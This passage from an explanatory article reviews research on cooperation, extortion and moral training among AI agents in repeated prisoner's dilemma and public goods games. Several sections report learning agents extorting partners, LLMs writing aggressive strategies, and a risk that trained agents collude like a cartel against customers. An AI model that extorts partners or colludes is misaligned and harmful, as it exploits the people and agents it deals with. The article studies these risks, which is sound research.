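To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the programs alone. It learned to recognise a program's behaviour during a game and switch to the best response. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gains.

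Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average. An adaptive partner will therefore cooperate in every round, for an average gain of 0.6. The extorter receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, so it earns 1.2, twice as much as its partner. In the experiment, the newcomer earned about 1.25 with the standard method and about 0.9 with the forecasting method. It would have earned 1 from mutual cooperation.

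The team then made two extorters play each other, so each faced the pressure it normally applied. In the example, cooperating returns 1.6 for every 1 given up, so each extorter gains by cooperating more often. The agents in the experiment also cooperated more as a game went on, and this increase grew with further training.

Training in the mixed pool combines these steps. The programs keep the agents adaptive, which makes them worth extorting, and the learners' attempts to extort one another push them towards cooperation. This also explains why labelling the opponents prevented cooperation. An agent that knows it is facing another learner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so it can defect and its partner can't influence it.

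This finding need not conflict with the use of reputation, which requires agents to recognise each other. The label on a learning agent showed only that it was a learner, while a reputation would also show how it had behaved.

### Small networks and language models

These agents were small networks, each with a memory of 128 numbers and only two moves, cooperate or defect, although a VentureBeat report calls them large language models. Alexander Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce the effect by using standard methods to train models against partners with different prompts, training or strategies. This is plausible, since language models already adapt to what they read, but the Google study did not test it.

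Cooperation might be harder to sustain with more capable agents. Weis and colleagues ran every game for exactly 100 rounds, so a player that reasoned backwards from the end would defect throughout. They argue that their networks were too small for the fixed ending to matter, but current language models may notice it, as Gemini 3 Pro apparently did in Affonso's ten-round games.

Cooperation was not always stable either. With the standard learning method, pairs of extorters began to cooperate, but some later returned to mutual defection. Agents in the mixed pool did not have this problem, perhaps because they kept meeting programs that required them to adapt.

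### Strategies written by language models

Competition can also select among strategies without changing a model's weights. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and GPT-4o turned them into computer programs.

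Twelve players then competed in tournaments, each using a randomly chosen strategy of its own kind in every match. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another player picked at random. Players with more points were more likely to be copied. This repeated until all 12 players were of one kind. Unlike the replicator dynamics in *CoopEval*, this method can let a successful strategy die out through bad luck.

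The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with only aggressive players. In some games, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed by mistake.

| Model and strategies | Equal start | Equal start, with mistakes | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12 aggressive, with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first drafts | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, revised | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first drafts | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
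| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |

If aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies were equally good, the aggressive ones would win about 33 runs from an equal start and 67 when eight players started out aggressive. They usually won fewer. The cooperative and neutral strategies behaved much alike, and most resembled tit-for-tat.

Aggression did best when it was already common. With GPT-4o's first drafts, two aggressive players averaged 1.81 points a round and two cooperative ones 3.00. When the two kinds met, the aggressive player averaged 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. Summed over a player's 11 opponents, these averages give cooperative players about 27 points and aggressive ones about 23 when both start equally common. With eight aggressive players, both kinds get 21.4. Aggression won 66 runs from that start, almost exactly its starting share. Cooperative agents may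 therefore need to be fairly common before competition helps them spread.

The models produced the revised strategies by criticising and rewriting their first drafts. Revision raised the average score for two aggressive GPT-4o players from 1.81 to 2.20, because they cooperated more. Cooperative strategies had little room to improve because they already scored close to the maximum for mutual cooperation. Willis and colleagues warn that better strategy-writing could make aggression more viable. From an equal start, Claude's aggressive strategies won 16 runs after revision, up from 4, which is unlikely to be chance. The increase for GPT-4o, from 14 to 19, could be chance.

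Mistakes also tended to help aggression. When every defection is deliberate, retaliation is clearly justified, but accidents give an aggressive player cover.

### Lessons from the wrong games

Training games can also teach agents to expect the worst. The written lessons that Madmoun and Lahlou gave to agents, described earlier, came from a curriculum of progressively harder games. The agents played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a public goods game, each for three rounds. The final test was a ten-round public goods game with punishment.

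| Earlier games | Average earnings in the final game | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | – |
| Public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All three, in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| All three, in order of difficulty | 153.6 | −27.4% |

With about 30 trials per row, the 6 per cent drop could be chance, but the 27.4 per cent drop is too large for that. Madmoun and Lahlou found what they call "learned pessimism" in 62 per cent of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum, compared with less than 5 per cent when agents received bland advice. The pessimism was correct for the early games, which had a known last round, but the agents wrongly applied it to a longer game in which they could punish defectors.

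The lessons were text in a prompt and did not change the models' weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training. Madmoun and Lahlou also did not test a curriculum that starts with games that reward cooperation, such as a stag hunt, or one with lessons written by people. The curriculum they tested failed, and they leave open whether a better one would work.

### New partners and new situations

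An agent that cooperates only with the partners it trained with is of limited use. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe a 2024 contest that tested agents for this problem. The contest used Concordia, a simulator in which agents interact through ordinary language. Contestants prepared agents for five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike or forming an alliance between villages. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

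In some scenarios, copies of the contestant's agent formed the majority, which tested whether they would keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. In others, a single copy joined a group with its own habits and had to fit in.

The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did clearly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scores were typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, the last of which social pressure depends on.

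Several contestants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios. But every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small, now old Google model, and contestants wrote code around it without training it. The contest therefore shows that cooperative skill can carry over poorly to new scenarios, but it cannot show whether training among varied partners would help or how current models would do.

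### Rewarding moral conduct

Developers could instead reward agents for behaving morally. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They based the rewards for some versions on the players' combined payoff (utilitarian) and for others on whether a move broke a moral rule (deontological). The training could make the model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the effect carried over to other simple games.

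*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the model had learned a general disposition. *Pedagogical Games*, a more recent conference paper, offers better evidence. Training a language model with moral rewards on purely numerical games cut its harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games whose complexity suited the model's ability, and not with two-player games of reciprocity. That is a reason for caution about the Google method, which also used a two-player game, although it differed in rewarding self-interest and testing much smaller networks.

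Prompting an agent to cooperate is easier than training it to, but less reliable. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) told GPT-3.5 to act as an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish character. The model followed these descriptions to some extent, most clearly in a single-round game about dividing money. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that agents built on more recent models often fail to act morally when doing so reduces their payoff, even when the moral context is explicit.

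Tewolde and colleagues object more broadly that moral training and prompting both depend on users or developers choosing to apply them. Suppose 80 per cent of agents always cooperate because of their training and the rest always defect. In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a cooperator would average 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points and a defector 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. A user who cares only about points would choose the defector. Developers can also train agents to be selfish. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes using small sets of examples to train one version of GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and another to be morally motivated.

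### Exploitation, further training and collusion

An agent's training reward determines how easily others can exploit it. Against a constant defector, cooperating yields a combined payoff of 0 + 5 = 5, while defecting yields 1 + 1 = 2. An agent trained only to maximise the total would therefore keep cooperating with the defector. A rule against betraying a partner that has just cooperated would still let the agent retaliate.

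Agents from the Google pool defect against programs that do not reward cooperation, so they are harder to exploit in this way. But the frozen agent in the extortion experiment was also adaptive, and the newcomer still took most of the gains. A publicly released language model with fixed weights is in a similar position, because anyone with enough access can train an opponent against it. Developers could test for this weakness before release by training an extorter against the model and measuring how much the extorter earns.

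Further training could also weaken a cooperative disposition. Tewolde and colleagues point out that learning agents tend to defect in single-round dilemmas when they optimise their own rewards. A developer might train a model among varied partners and then train it further on tasks that reward only its own results. None of these studies shows whether a language model would keep cooperating after that, so developers would need to repeat the tests with partners after each later stage of training.

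Collusion is a risk even if the disposition to cooperate lasts. The pressures that led Google's agents to cooperate could also lead sellers to form a cartel. The reward in that study covered only the two players, so they had no reason to consider customers. A developer who trains trading agents this way could subtract customers' losses from the reward and check how the agents set prices when they meet sellers they have not trained with.
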